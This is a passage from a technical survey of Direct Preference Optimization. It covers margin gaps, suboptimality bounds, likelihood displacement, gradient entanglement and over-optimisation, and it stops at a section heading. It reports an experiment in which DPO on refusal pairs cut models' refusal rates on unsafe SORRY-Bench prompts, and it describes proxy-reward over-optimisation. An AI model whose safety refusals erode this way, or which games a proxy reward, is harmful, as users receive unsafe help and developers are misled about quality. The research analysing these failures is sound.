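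To support their claim about the two gaps, Chowdhury and colleagues cite a strong correlation in these experiments between evaluation accuracy and average reward. But evaluation accuracy here means reward accuracy, not the size of the margin, and the two can differ. In the two-prompt example, reward accuracy is only 50% even though the average margin is exactly optimal. The preprint also does not report a correlation coefficient or list accuracy figures alongside the rewards, so readers cannot judge how strong the relationship was.

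A model can classify preferences more accurately than another and still generate worse text. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* tested how well models trained on everyday plans could classify preferences between plans from different sources. DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% on pairs like those in training to 61.6% and 66.3% on pairs that included GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 plans. Conservative DPO had the best average accuracy, but its own plans won only 35.7% of comparisons with GPT-4's, compared with 66.2% for DPO's. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a 30-point gap is hard to attribute to variation between runs.

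### A faster bound for DPO

Other theorems do bound how far a DPO policy falls short of the best one, without using the margin gap. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study log-linear policies with rewards between 0 and 1 that are linear in known features. They compare the trained policy with the policy that earns the most reward when there is no KL penalty. Leaving out a small regularising term, they show that DPO's shortfall is

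D + Θ( Λ · (d + 1) / (βn) )

D is the reward lost because training keeps the policy near the reference model. Λ is large when the pairs barely vary in some feature direction. The symbol Θ means that the rate is also a lower bound. Nika and colleagues construct a hard case in which DPO cannot improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

This bound shrinks as 1/n, while that of Chowdhury and colleagues shrinks as 1/√n, mainly because the two results bound different quantities. The closed form of the optimal policy implies that any policy falls short of the maximum of the regularised objective (reward minus the KL penalty) by exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. For small errors, this divergence grows with the square of the parameter error. Squaring an error of order √(d/n)/β and multiplying by β gives d/(βn). Chowdhury and colleagues bound the reward alone, using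 Pinsker's inequality, which introduces the square root of the divergence.

With the same values of d, n and β as before, (d + 1)/(βn) is 0.68. Since features have length at most 1 in this setting, Λ is at least 32 unless the regularising term is large. The bound on the shortfall is then about 22, although the shortfall cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take at least 13 million pairs, which is far below 8 trillion but still about 50 times the 245,898 pairs used for Apertus 1.5. The Θ may also hide large constants, because the matching theorem for RLHF contains an exponentially small sigmoid slope like γ.

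In this formula, a smaller β reduces D but increases the statistical error, which makes β hard to choose. Nika and colleagues find the best balance when β is of order √(d/n), which would be about 0.26 here. If the true reward is not linear in the features, RLHF has an additional error that more data cannot remove. DPO can shrink the corresponding error by lowering β as the dataset grows, provided the divergence between the best log-linear policy and the true optimum stays finite.

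### A guarantee from squared error and broad coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, drop the log-linear assumption and start from two conditions. The first is that the policy's implicit reward, scaled by β and including the log Z(x) term, is close to the true reward. They measure this by the mean squared error m on responses from the reference model. The second is global coverage, which means that no policy under consideration gives any response more than C times its probability under the reference model. The trained policy's shortfall on the regularised objective is then

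J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O( C · √m )

The proof starts from the fact that a DPO policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward. The policy can therefore be suboptimal under the true reward only if the implicit reward is too low for the optimal policy's responses or too high for the DPO policy's own. The first condition limits these errors on the reference model's responses, and the factor C extends this limit to responses from the optimal and DPO policies. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt does not change which policy is optimal.

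Squaring the errors prevents the cancellation that makes the margin gap unreliable. In the two-prompt example, the reward differences are off by 4 and −4. These errors average zero, but their squares average 16.

Global coverage is the harder condition for a language model to meet. An ordinary 300-token response can have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵ under the reference model. If the policy class includes a policy that always produces this response, C must be at least 10⁶⁵. The theorem still holds, but no achievable reward error would make the bound useful. Log-linear policies reduce the problem because responses share features. In an example from Song and colleagues, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), so the scores of any two determine the score of the third, even if it never appears in the data.

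Without such sharing, the guarantee can fail completely. Song and colleagues consider a reference model that gives all its probability to two of three responses. If the policy's implicit rewards for those two are both too low by 0.01, with β = 0.1, each has about 90.5% of its optimal probability, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which the reference model never produces. The squared error is only 0.0001 and the margin between the first two responses is exactly optimal, but the KL divergence is infinite, so the regularised objective is minus infinity.

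RLHF needs less coverage because it samples from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to those samples. Song and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. Coverage then has to hold only for policies within that distance.

They tested the explanation with HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty calculated on the policy's own samples and needs no new preference labels. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, averaged over three runs. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 45 to 27 nats and the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. These gains support the view that DPO's fixed pairs leave part of the policy's behaviour uncontrolled. HyPO still had a lower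 win rate than PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm.

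## Can a policy with the right margin put its probability in the wrong place?

A policy can have the optimal margin on every pair in its dataset and still give almost all its probability to a bad response that appears in none of them. The margin depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so it stays the same when both probabilities fall by the same factor.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, w, l and z, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the dataset contains only pairs of w and l. With β = 1/ln 10, or about 0.43, each extra point of reward multiplies the ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference model by 10.

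| Policy | Probability of w | Probability of l | Probability of z | Margin of w over l (nats) | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Optimal policy | 0.905 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Misplaced policy | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 2.30 | −0.98 |

The misplaced policy has a margin gap of zero, yet it is far worse than the reference model. In the earlier two-prompt example, the DPO loss showed the problem. Here the policy has the same loss on the pair as the optimal policy and ranks w above l, so the loss, reward accuracy and ranking accuracy all fail to detect it.

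Pairs containing z would reveal the misplaced probability. The optimal margins are 4.61 nats for w over z and 2.30 for l over z, while the misplaced policy has −5.29 and −7.59. Only one policy has the correct margin on every pair. If two policies agree on all margins, their log-probabilities differ by the same constant for every response, and since both sets of probabilities sum to one, that constant must be zero. It is enough to check a chain of pairs that links all the responses, which takes two pairs in this example.

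When w and l are the only pair, every policy that gives w probability 10t, l probability t and everything else 1 − 11t has the optimal margin. But the expected reward of these policies is 21t − 1, which rises from almost −1 to 0.91 as t grows from near zero to 1/11. No dataset can link all the responses a language model might write, so the guarantees in the previous section need strong coverage assumptions.

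Training would not produce the misplaced policy if each response had its own score. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO does not update the score of a response that never appears in the pairs. It would raise w's score, lower l's by the same amount and leave z's unchanged. When the margin reached 2.30 nats, the probabilities of w, l and z would be 0.795, 0.079 and 0.126, so z, like l, would have lost probability. In a language model, however, responses share parameters, so an update computed from w and l also changes z's score.

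### Gradient entanglement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the pattern described earlier, in which chosen responses become less likely although the margin rises, likelihood displacement. Its definition compares the average log-probability of the chosen responses before and after a training run that reduced the loss.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain how a single gradient step can do this. Let g_w be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, meaning the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and let g_l be the same for the rejected response. DPO moves the parameters along g_w − g_l. For a small step, up to a common positive factor, the changes are

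chosen: ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l

rejected: g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²

Subtracting the second change from the first gives ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the margin does not fall. Each log-probability can still rise or fall, because its change includes the inner product g_w·g_l. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement. These made-up values show the possible outcomes.

| ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | g_w·g_l | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
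| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The chosen response loses probability when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger. Yuan and colleagues often observed larger gradients for rejected responses, which fits the common pattern of both probabilities falling. The last row shows a different problem, since the rejected response becomes more likely. If that response contains unsafe instructions, the developer wanted it to become less likely, but the failure can't be seen from the margin because the margin still rises.

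### Pairs that differ in only a few tokens

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) found in *Smaug* that chosen log-probabilities fell when the two responses in each pair were nearly identical. Yuan and colleagues worked out the effect token by token for responses that differ in one word and then continue with the same text. The chosen response gains probability at the differing word but loses some at every shared token after it.

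A token that appears in both responses can lose probability because DPO pushes its score up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, with unequal strength. Each push is stronger where the model is less sure of the token. Suppose the token has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen wording and 0.7 after the rejected wording. The upward push is proportional to 0.1 and the downward push to 0.3, so the net effect is downward if each push changes the score equally in both contexts. This assumes, following Pal and colleagues, that the model predicts the shared text more confidently after the chosen wording.

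If only one alternative token is possible, the formula gives a fall of 0.04 in this token's log-probability, in units of the step size. The differing word gains 1 in the same units if both versions start at a probability of 0.5. A shared ending of 25 such tokens would cancel that gain, and a longer one would make the whole chosen response less likely.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen log-probability rose. It fell when both responses continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". This pattern matches the theory, but the measured gradients did not meet the theory's condition for a fall in either of the cases where one occurred. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose.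 The experiment is therefore better evidence that shared text contributes to the fall than that the exact inequality holds.

### Similar hidden representations

Razin and colleagues found that the chosen response can lose probability even when each response is a single token, with no shared text after it. Their explanation starts with how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, called its unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of the two lists.

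DPO on one pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Any token whose unembedding points the same way gets a higher score, whether or not it appears in the data. Suppose the embeddings are one-dimensional and the unembeddings of "Yes", "No" and "Never" are −1, 1 and 2. Training to prefer "No" to "Never" then moves the hidden embedding in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. A step of length 1 lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so the margin rises by 1 nat. It also raises the score of "Yes" by 1, so the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to that of "No" grows by a factor of 7.4.

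Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and training also changes the unembeddings, which tends to help the chosen token. But in the models Razin and colleagues measured, the difference between the two unembeddings was mostly orthogonal to the chosen token's unembedding. They also prove that if training updates only the unembeddings and the hidden embedding stays fixed, the chosen token in a single pair never loses probability. Yuan and colleagues used the same restriction to get their positive result for one-token responses, so the two theories are compatible.

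For longer responses, the theory depends on the hidden embeddings at every position. Write S_w for the sum of these embeddings over the chosen response and S_l for the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

CHES = S_w·S_l − ‖S_w‖²

A higher score predicts more displacement. With S_w = (3, 1), the score is 14 − 10 = 4 if S_l = (4, 2), and 6 − 10 = −4 if S_l = (1, 3). The formula simplifies the theory by setting certain coefficients to one, although on average only a little over 69% of them were positive in the models and datasets tested.

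Razin and colleagues tested the prediction by ranking UltraFeedback pairs by CHES score, taking 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, and running DPO on each group separately. The log-probabilities of chosen responses fell more in higher-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the falls. Nearly identical wording may matter mainly in datasets built from small edits, because responses in ordinary chat data usually differ in many places.

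The score also depends on length. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. This may have contributed to the damage Lu and colleagues saw when every chosen response was shorter than the rejected one.

### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In their simplest experiments, each prompt was a question about whether the model would make a given statement, and each answer was one token. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 such prompts, then did ten separate DPO runs, each with 100 steps on a single prompt. They discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's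 probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

| Model | Preference | Fall in chosen token | Similar tokens that gained | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variant of "No" | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" | None |
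| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

In the third row, the probability of "Yes" fell almost to zero, but this was harmless because the probability went to the same word in lower case or with a space in front. In the other rows, the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, and some of the probability went to a different answer.

Most of these reversals were temporary. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average in OLMo's eight stable runs, but by step 100, variants of "no" had gained the most. Llama's "Sure" had also recovered by then, and no token with a different meaning was among the three that gained the most in any stable run in the table. The experiments show that DPO can push a model towards the opposite answer, but not that this effect lasts in longer runs.

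In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to generate two responses to each of several hundred prompts from the SORRY-Bench safety benchmark. They always ranked a refusal above compliance and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. After one epoch of DPO on these pairs, the models refused fewer of the training prompts.

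| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training was like teaching a model to prefer "No" to "Never". Probability moved away from the chosen refusals and towards compliance. Training only on the pairs of two refusals also lowered the refusal rate. This is strong evidence for this explanation, because those pairs contain no harmful responses for the model to imitate.

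The fall might have been smaller with more cautious training settings. For each model, the researchers used the largest learning rate that still reduced the loss, which was 50 times the rate in their UltraFeedback experiments. Still, a developer checking only the loss and the margin would have had no reason to reject these runs.

### Why some decline is expected

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that falling likelihoods are a normal result of moving away from the reference model. Averaged over responses that the reference model writes, the log-ratio is

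average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Because of the minus sign, this average cannot rise above zero, where it starts, so any policy that differs from the reference model makes that model's responses less likely on average. In the three-response example, the average is −1.03 nats even for the optimal policy.

A good response can still gain probability. The optimal policy raises the log-probability of w by 0.82 nats and lowers those of l and z to compensate. The argument applies directly to chosen responses only if the reference model reproduces their distribution. Developers approximate this by fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO.

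A related calculation applies when the reference model writes both responses in every pair. The chosen and rejected log-ratios then add up to −2 KL(π_ref ‖ π) on average, and their difference is the margin M. Solving for the chosen one gives

average chosen log-ratio = M/2 − KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The chosen responses therefore gain log-probability on average only if half the margin exceeds the divergence. Suppose the reference model in the three-response example generates both responses in every pair, so that some pairs contain the same response twice, and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. The optimal policy has a margin of 1.07 nats, so its average chosen log-ratio is 0.54 − 1.03 = −0.49, which meets the definition of likelihood displacement. Some of the chosen responses are l or z, either because the alternative was no better or because the rater preferred the worse response, and the optimal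 policy should make these responses less likely.

Rafailov and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries. The implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell when the model was fine-tuned before DPO, but the chosen rewards stayed above zero when it wasn't. Razin and colleagues also found declines in models without prior fine-tuning. In one, the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.99 to almost zero at some point in training. Fine-tuning on chosen responses makes a decline more likely, but it is not the only cause.

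Whether a decline in the chosen response's probability matters depends on how many other good responses exist and whether they receive the lost probability. For an open-ended request, thousands of answers may be as good as the chosen one. DPO has improved many chat models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless for such requests. It is also harmless if the policy already writes better responses than the chosen ones.

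In mathematics, few solutions are correct, so probability taken from a correct solution will probably go to a wrong one. A decline in the probability of chosen responses also matters more when they are expert demonstrations or come from a much stronger model. For refusals, a change in wording matters little, but a change from refusing to complying is a failure. The KL identity cannot distinguish these cases because it measures how far the policy has moved away from the reference model's text, not what it generates instead.

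### Anchoring the chosen response

The simplest remedy adds a likelihood term, −λ log π(y_w|x), to the DPO loss, so that training also imitates the chosen response. The weight DPO gives to both responses' gradients shrinks as the margin grows, but the added term's weight stays at λ. With β = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and summed log-probabilities, the chosen response's gradient initially has 3 times the weight of the rejected one's, and about 9 times at a margin of 20 nats.

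DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, acts only when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. In Yuan and colleagues' notation, the input to the sigmoid becomes

βh − λ · max( 0, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_w|x) )

Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 3 nats and that of the rejected response by 13, with β = 0.1 and λ = 1. Under DPO, the scaled margin is 1 and the loss is 0.31. DPO-Positive subtracts 3 from that margin, which raises the loss to 2.13. This discourages a decline in the chosen response but doesn't prevent it, since pushing the rejected response down by another 30 nats would bring the loss back to 0.31.

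Both remedies work by giving the chosen gradient more weight, but too much weight has a drawback. The second row of the gradient table, with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, changes as follows.

| Weight on chosen relative to rejected | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 11 (DPO-Positive, β = 0.1, λ = 1) | +39 | +46 | −7 |

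A weight of 1.5 raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. A weight of 11 raises both, but raises the rejected one more. Yuan and colleagues propose setting the weight to the ratio of the gradients' lengths, which is 1.5 here. This is equivalent to dividing each gradient by its own length. To first order, it never lowers the chosen log-probability or raises the rejected one.

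When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries, the log-probabilities of chosen responses fell under DPO but rose consistently under DPO-Positive and three other methods with a likelihood term. This shows that the likelihood term controls the quantity it targets, but the curves don't measure whether the summaries improved.

Razin and colleagues tested the likelihood term on refusals, using the coefficient that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The term prevented the fall in refusal rates for both models. Filtering the data raised refusal rates more than the likelihood term did. For this, they divided each pair's CHES score by response length, kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores and trained with ordinary DPO. Most of the pairs they removed contained two responses of the same type.

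The comparison is uneven because the filtered dataset was much smaller than the full one. Of the benchmark's 435 usable prompts, 85% were for training, so the filtered dataset had only about 18 pairs. That is less than one batch of 32, while the full dataset filled about 12 batches. Less training could explain why refusal rates did not fall, although it would not by itself make them rise. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more brought the problem back.

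A further test used human-labelled pairs from a range of models, each pair with one refusal and one harmful response. DPO on these pairs increased the log-probabilities of the chosen responses and did not reduce refusals. The learning rate was a fifth of that used for the original pairs, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result supports choosing pairs whose responses differ in the behaviour the developer wants to change.

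### Later work on displacement

Later papers also report the problem, which sometimes appears after an initial improvement. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected one falls throughout. A developer who checks only the first part of a run could miss the decline. The paper proposes a bilevel method, in which one optimisation problem constrains another.

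*ACPO* (2026) finds a similar pattern in models that process images and text. Under DPO, the implicit reward of chosen responses rises at first but declines markedly after step 1,000. ACPO puts most of the pressure on the rejected response instead. The chosen reward then rises by about 8.5 and stays level, while the margin between the two rewards is as large as under DPO or slightly larger. Similar margins can therefore occur with very different changes in the chosen reward.

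*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which DPO drives the probabilities of both responses towards zero. In the three-response example, this happens as t shrinks while the margin stays at 2.30 nats. Instead of the KL divergence, the paper uses other members of a broader family of divergences to penalize departures from the reference model.

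*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for direct alignment methods. It argues that pairs unsuitable for a margin-based loss can still be useful for training. Its alternative method evaluates small parameter changes and favours those that raise the likelihood of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. The criterion therefore depends on the direction in which each likelihood moves, whereas any change that widens the gap between them improves a margin-based loss.

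## Does a growing margin mean better rankings and better generations?

Few incorrect rankings become correct as the margin grows, and generated text improves alongside it for only part of a training run. To correct a ranking, the margin has to grow past an exact threshold. The evidence on generated text comes from experiments, most of which tracked ranking accuracy, reward accuracy or the loss instead of the margin.

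### The loss at which a ranking flips

Let c be the number of nats by which the reference model favours the rejected response. Chen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most

−log σ(βc)

This follows because, if m is the policy's raw margin, h = m + c and the loss is −log σ(β(m + c)). The loss falls as m rises, and it equals the threshold when m is zero, where the two responses are equally likely. In the earlier pair, c was 20 and β was 0.1, so the threshold is 0.127, and the policy's loss of 0.26 was still about twice that.

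The threshold falls quickly as the reference model's error grows. These values are for β = 0.1.

| c (nats) | Loss at the flip | Gradient weight at the flip | Rater agreement needed for the optimal policy to flip the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 99.995% |

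The last column is calculated from the optimal margin, logit(α)/β. The optimal policy reverses the reference model's order only if this margin exceeds c. With 80% agreement and c = 20, it does not, so a trained policy that ranks the pair correctly has exceeded the optimal margin.

A smaller β makes the ranking easier to flip. With β = 0.01 and c = 20, it flips at a loss of 0.598, where the gradient weight is still 0.45.

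IPO can make it impossible to correct a wrong ranking, because its loss has a finite target for how much the margin should increase over the reference model's. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference model favors the rejected response by c nats, and c is larger than 1/(2β), a policy with zero IPO loss on that pair must still rank it wrongly. With β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, so a perfect fit to a pair with c = 20 leaves the rejected response ahead by 15 nats.

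### How many rankings flip in practice

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues, with three seeds each, and tracked how each model ranked 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia runs, the loss kept falling and the margins kept rising, except on pairs that the model went from ranking correctly to ranking incorrectly. But at the lowest validation loss, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked incorrectly. If the reference model gets half the pairs wrong, that adds at most 5 percentage points to ranking accuracy. Larger gains came only long after the model had begun to overfit. Until then, the margin grew mostly on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

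In one of the hardest pairs, a user says they will check a review site for a VPN service. The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice about VPNs, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model favours the rejected response by 457.6 nats. With β = 0.1, the policy would rank the chosen response higher only once the loss fell to about 10⁻²⁰. After training, the average loss on this pair was 3.05, far above the untrained model's 0.69, so the margin had become negative in at least one of the three runs. The other two pairs that Chen and colleagues print as hard to learn also ended with average losses above 0.69.

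Ranking accuracy changes just as little in published models. This table gives their accuracy on AlpacaFarm's validation pairs, excluding ties. The last column gives the accuracy that Chen and colleagues calculated for an optimal policy from four raters' votes on each pair. It is the median over five values of β between 0.01 and 10.

| Model | Log-probabilities | Before DPO | After DPO | Idealised median |
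| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr 7B | Summed | 41.5% | 42.1% | 99% |
| Zephyr 7B | Averaged over tokens | 54.5% | 54.3% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B | Summed | 41.9% | 42.1% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 7B | Averaged over tokens | 53.2% | 53.4% | 97% |

The idealised figures for summed log-probabilities look too high. At β = 10, a unanimous vote moves the optimal policy only 0.69 nats from the reference model, and a three-to-one vote moves it 0.11 nats. But Chen and colleagues report an idealised accuracy of at least 90% for Zephyr at every β they tried. To reach 90% from the starting accuracy of 41.5%, almost half of all pairs would need reference margins between −0.69 and 0 nats, a tiny range for whole responses. The "before" and "after" columns don't depend on this calculation, so they are better evidence that DPO barely changed the rankings.

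### Whether the ranking matters

Chen and colleagues also raise a safety concern. Developers have language models judge other models' responses and improve themselves, so a model that ranks responses badly could reinforce its own mistakes.

The opposing argument is that DPO's derivation sets a target for the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, and a policy can meet that target exactly while ranking a pair wrongly. Chen and colleagues themselves point out that a model that classifies preference pairs well may still write poor text.

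Longer responses strengthen this point because they can be worded in more ways. Suppose that, in the VPN conversation, a policy writes "You're welcome." 1% of the time and good advice 99% of the time, spread evenly over 10⁶⁰ different wordings. Each wording then has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so the policy ranks it below "You're welcome." by about 134 nats. The ranking is wrong, yet the user gets good advice 99 times out of 100. Ranking accuracy compares the probabilities of single texts, but the user's chance of getting good advice depends on the total probability of all the good ones.

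As with likelihood displacement, how much a wrong ranking means depends on the number of equally good answers. It means much more when the choice is between "Yes" and "No", because the probability of the recorded response is then close to the probability of the behaviour.

### Does DPO assume a good reference model?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, take the stricter view that a policy should rank the chosen response first. They argue that DPO's derivation from the RLHF objective relies on a hidden assumption, namely that the optimal RLHF policy itself prefers the chosen response in every pair. Since the optimal policy adds (reward gap)/β to the reference model's raw margin, the assumption holds only if

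log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) > −(reward gap)/β

If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than this, the KL penalty outweighs the reward and the optimal policy still ranks the rejected response higher. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF then optimise different objectives. RLHF trades off reward against divergence from the reference model, while DPO only increases the policy's advantage over it.

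They define an undesirable solution space, the set of policies that favour the chosen response more than the reference model does but still give the rejected response a higher probability. The policy in the worked example is in this set because its raw margin rose from −20 to −8 but is still negative. The gradient weakens as a policy approaches the boundary where the raw margin is zero, so training may leave the policy stuck in the set. The table of thresholds supports this for large errors, since the weight at the boundary is 0.12 when c is 20 and less than 0.0001 when c is 100.

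The claim about equivalence is less convincing. DPO replaces a reward gap with β times a difference between log-ratios, and this identity holds whether the optimal policy's raw margin is positive or negative. For the worked pair with 80% agreement, the optimal RLHF policy has a raw margin of −6.1 nats. DPO trained on many labels for the pair converges to the same margin, so the two methods agree even though the assumption of a positive margin fails.

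They do diverge when each pair has a single label, because DPO then has no finite target. But that also happens with a good reference model, and it pushes the policy towards the labelled order. Yang and colleagues' inequality is best read as an exact test of whether the optimal policy will rank a pair in the labelled order. Many real pairs will fail it, because reference models often rank the rejected response higher.

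Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a constraint to the RLHF objective so that the optimal policy favours the chosen response. They report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks. Whether the constraint is desirable depends on the pairs. Enforcing it on the VPN pair would mean shifting the margin by more than 457 nats to make a long paragraph more likely than a two-word response.

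### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues also examined whether models that rank responses more accurately generate better text. They took checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B from a DPO run on Anthropic's dialogues and measured each one's ranking accuracy and its win rate against the reference model. To estimate the win rate, they had GPT-4 judge 500 responses to training prompts.

Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising slightly while the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling too, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting.

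Ranking accuracy is only a proxy for the margin, but the test loss sets a lower bound on the average scaled margin. The loss is a convex function of the scaled margin, so the average loss is at least the loss at the average margin. An average loss of 0.6 therefore requires an average scaled margin of at least 0.20, and a loss of 0.5 requires at least 0.43. This minimum rose as the test loss fell, so a developer watching held-out pairs would have seen little sign of trouble in these measures.

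In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed how strongly the reference model enters the loss:

−log σ( β · [ m + γc ] )

A larger γ gives the reference model more influence. At γ = 0 the reference model drops out, and γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO. One model was trained for each of nine values of γ from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together among the models with γ of 1.25 or more.

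They speculate that a model writes well mostly because of its pretraining, and that optimising the margin too much damages this ability. While the model stays close to the reference model, fitting the preference pairs better also improves the text it generates, but as it moves further away, the pairs no longer resemble what it writes.

The evidence is limited to one model and one dataset. With 500 judged responses, the standard error of a win rate is about 2 points, so small declines between neighbouring checkpoints could be due to chance.

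### Over-optimisation

The win rate shows the same rise and fall as the policy diverges further from the reference model. This resembles a known problem in RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained a second reward model on its labels. Optimising a policy against the second model for too long lowered its score from the gold model, even as its score from the second model kept rising.

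Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC. For each method and size, they tried seven values of β, each allowing a different divergence. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

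For all three methods, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell. With a small β, which allows the largest divergence, the models did best after only a quarter of an epoch. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's win rate declined less, and with IPO it declined little or not at all.

A formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well:

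R(d) = d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data, and R peaks where log d = a/b − 1. If a is 3 and b is 1, for example, R rises from 6.7 at a KL divergence of 20 nats to a peak of 7.4 at 55 nats, then falls to 5.0 at 200 nats. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the data show that R rises and then falls more clearly than they support this particular curve.

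Rafailov and colleagues then compared win rates with reward accuracy and training loss, both of which training software logs. For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from model size. Larger models classified pairs more accurately and wrote better summaries, but among models of the same size the correlation disappeared. Training loss predicted the win rate no better.

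A correlation found by comparing margins or accuracies across models of different sizes may not help developers choose between two runs of the same model, which is the choice they usually face.

They also plotted win rates against the average implicit reward of held-out chosen responses, one of the two terms in the margin. As likelihood displacement took this reward below zero, the win rate first rose and then declined.

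They attribute the decline to the poor coverage discussed earlier. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, they fine-tuned a small network on the preferred sequence and then applied each of the three losses. In each case, the probabilities of both sequences in the pair fell, and the network gave substantial probability to sequences outside it. Correcting for response length did not prevent over-optimisation on the summaries, so length was not the only feature the models exploited.

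### Comparing the margin itself with output quality

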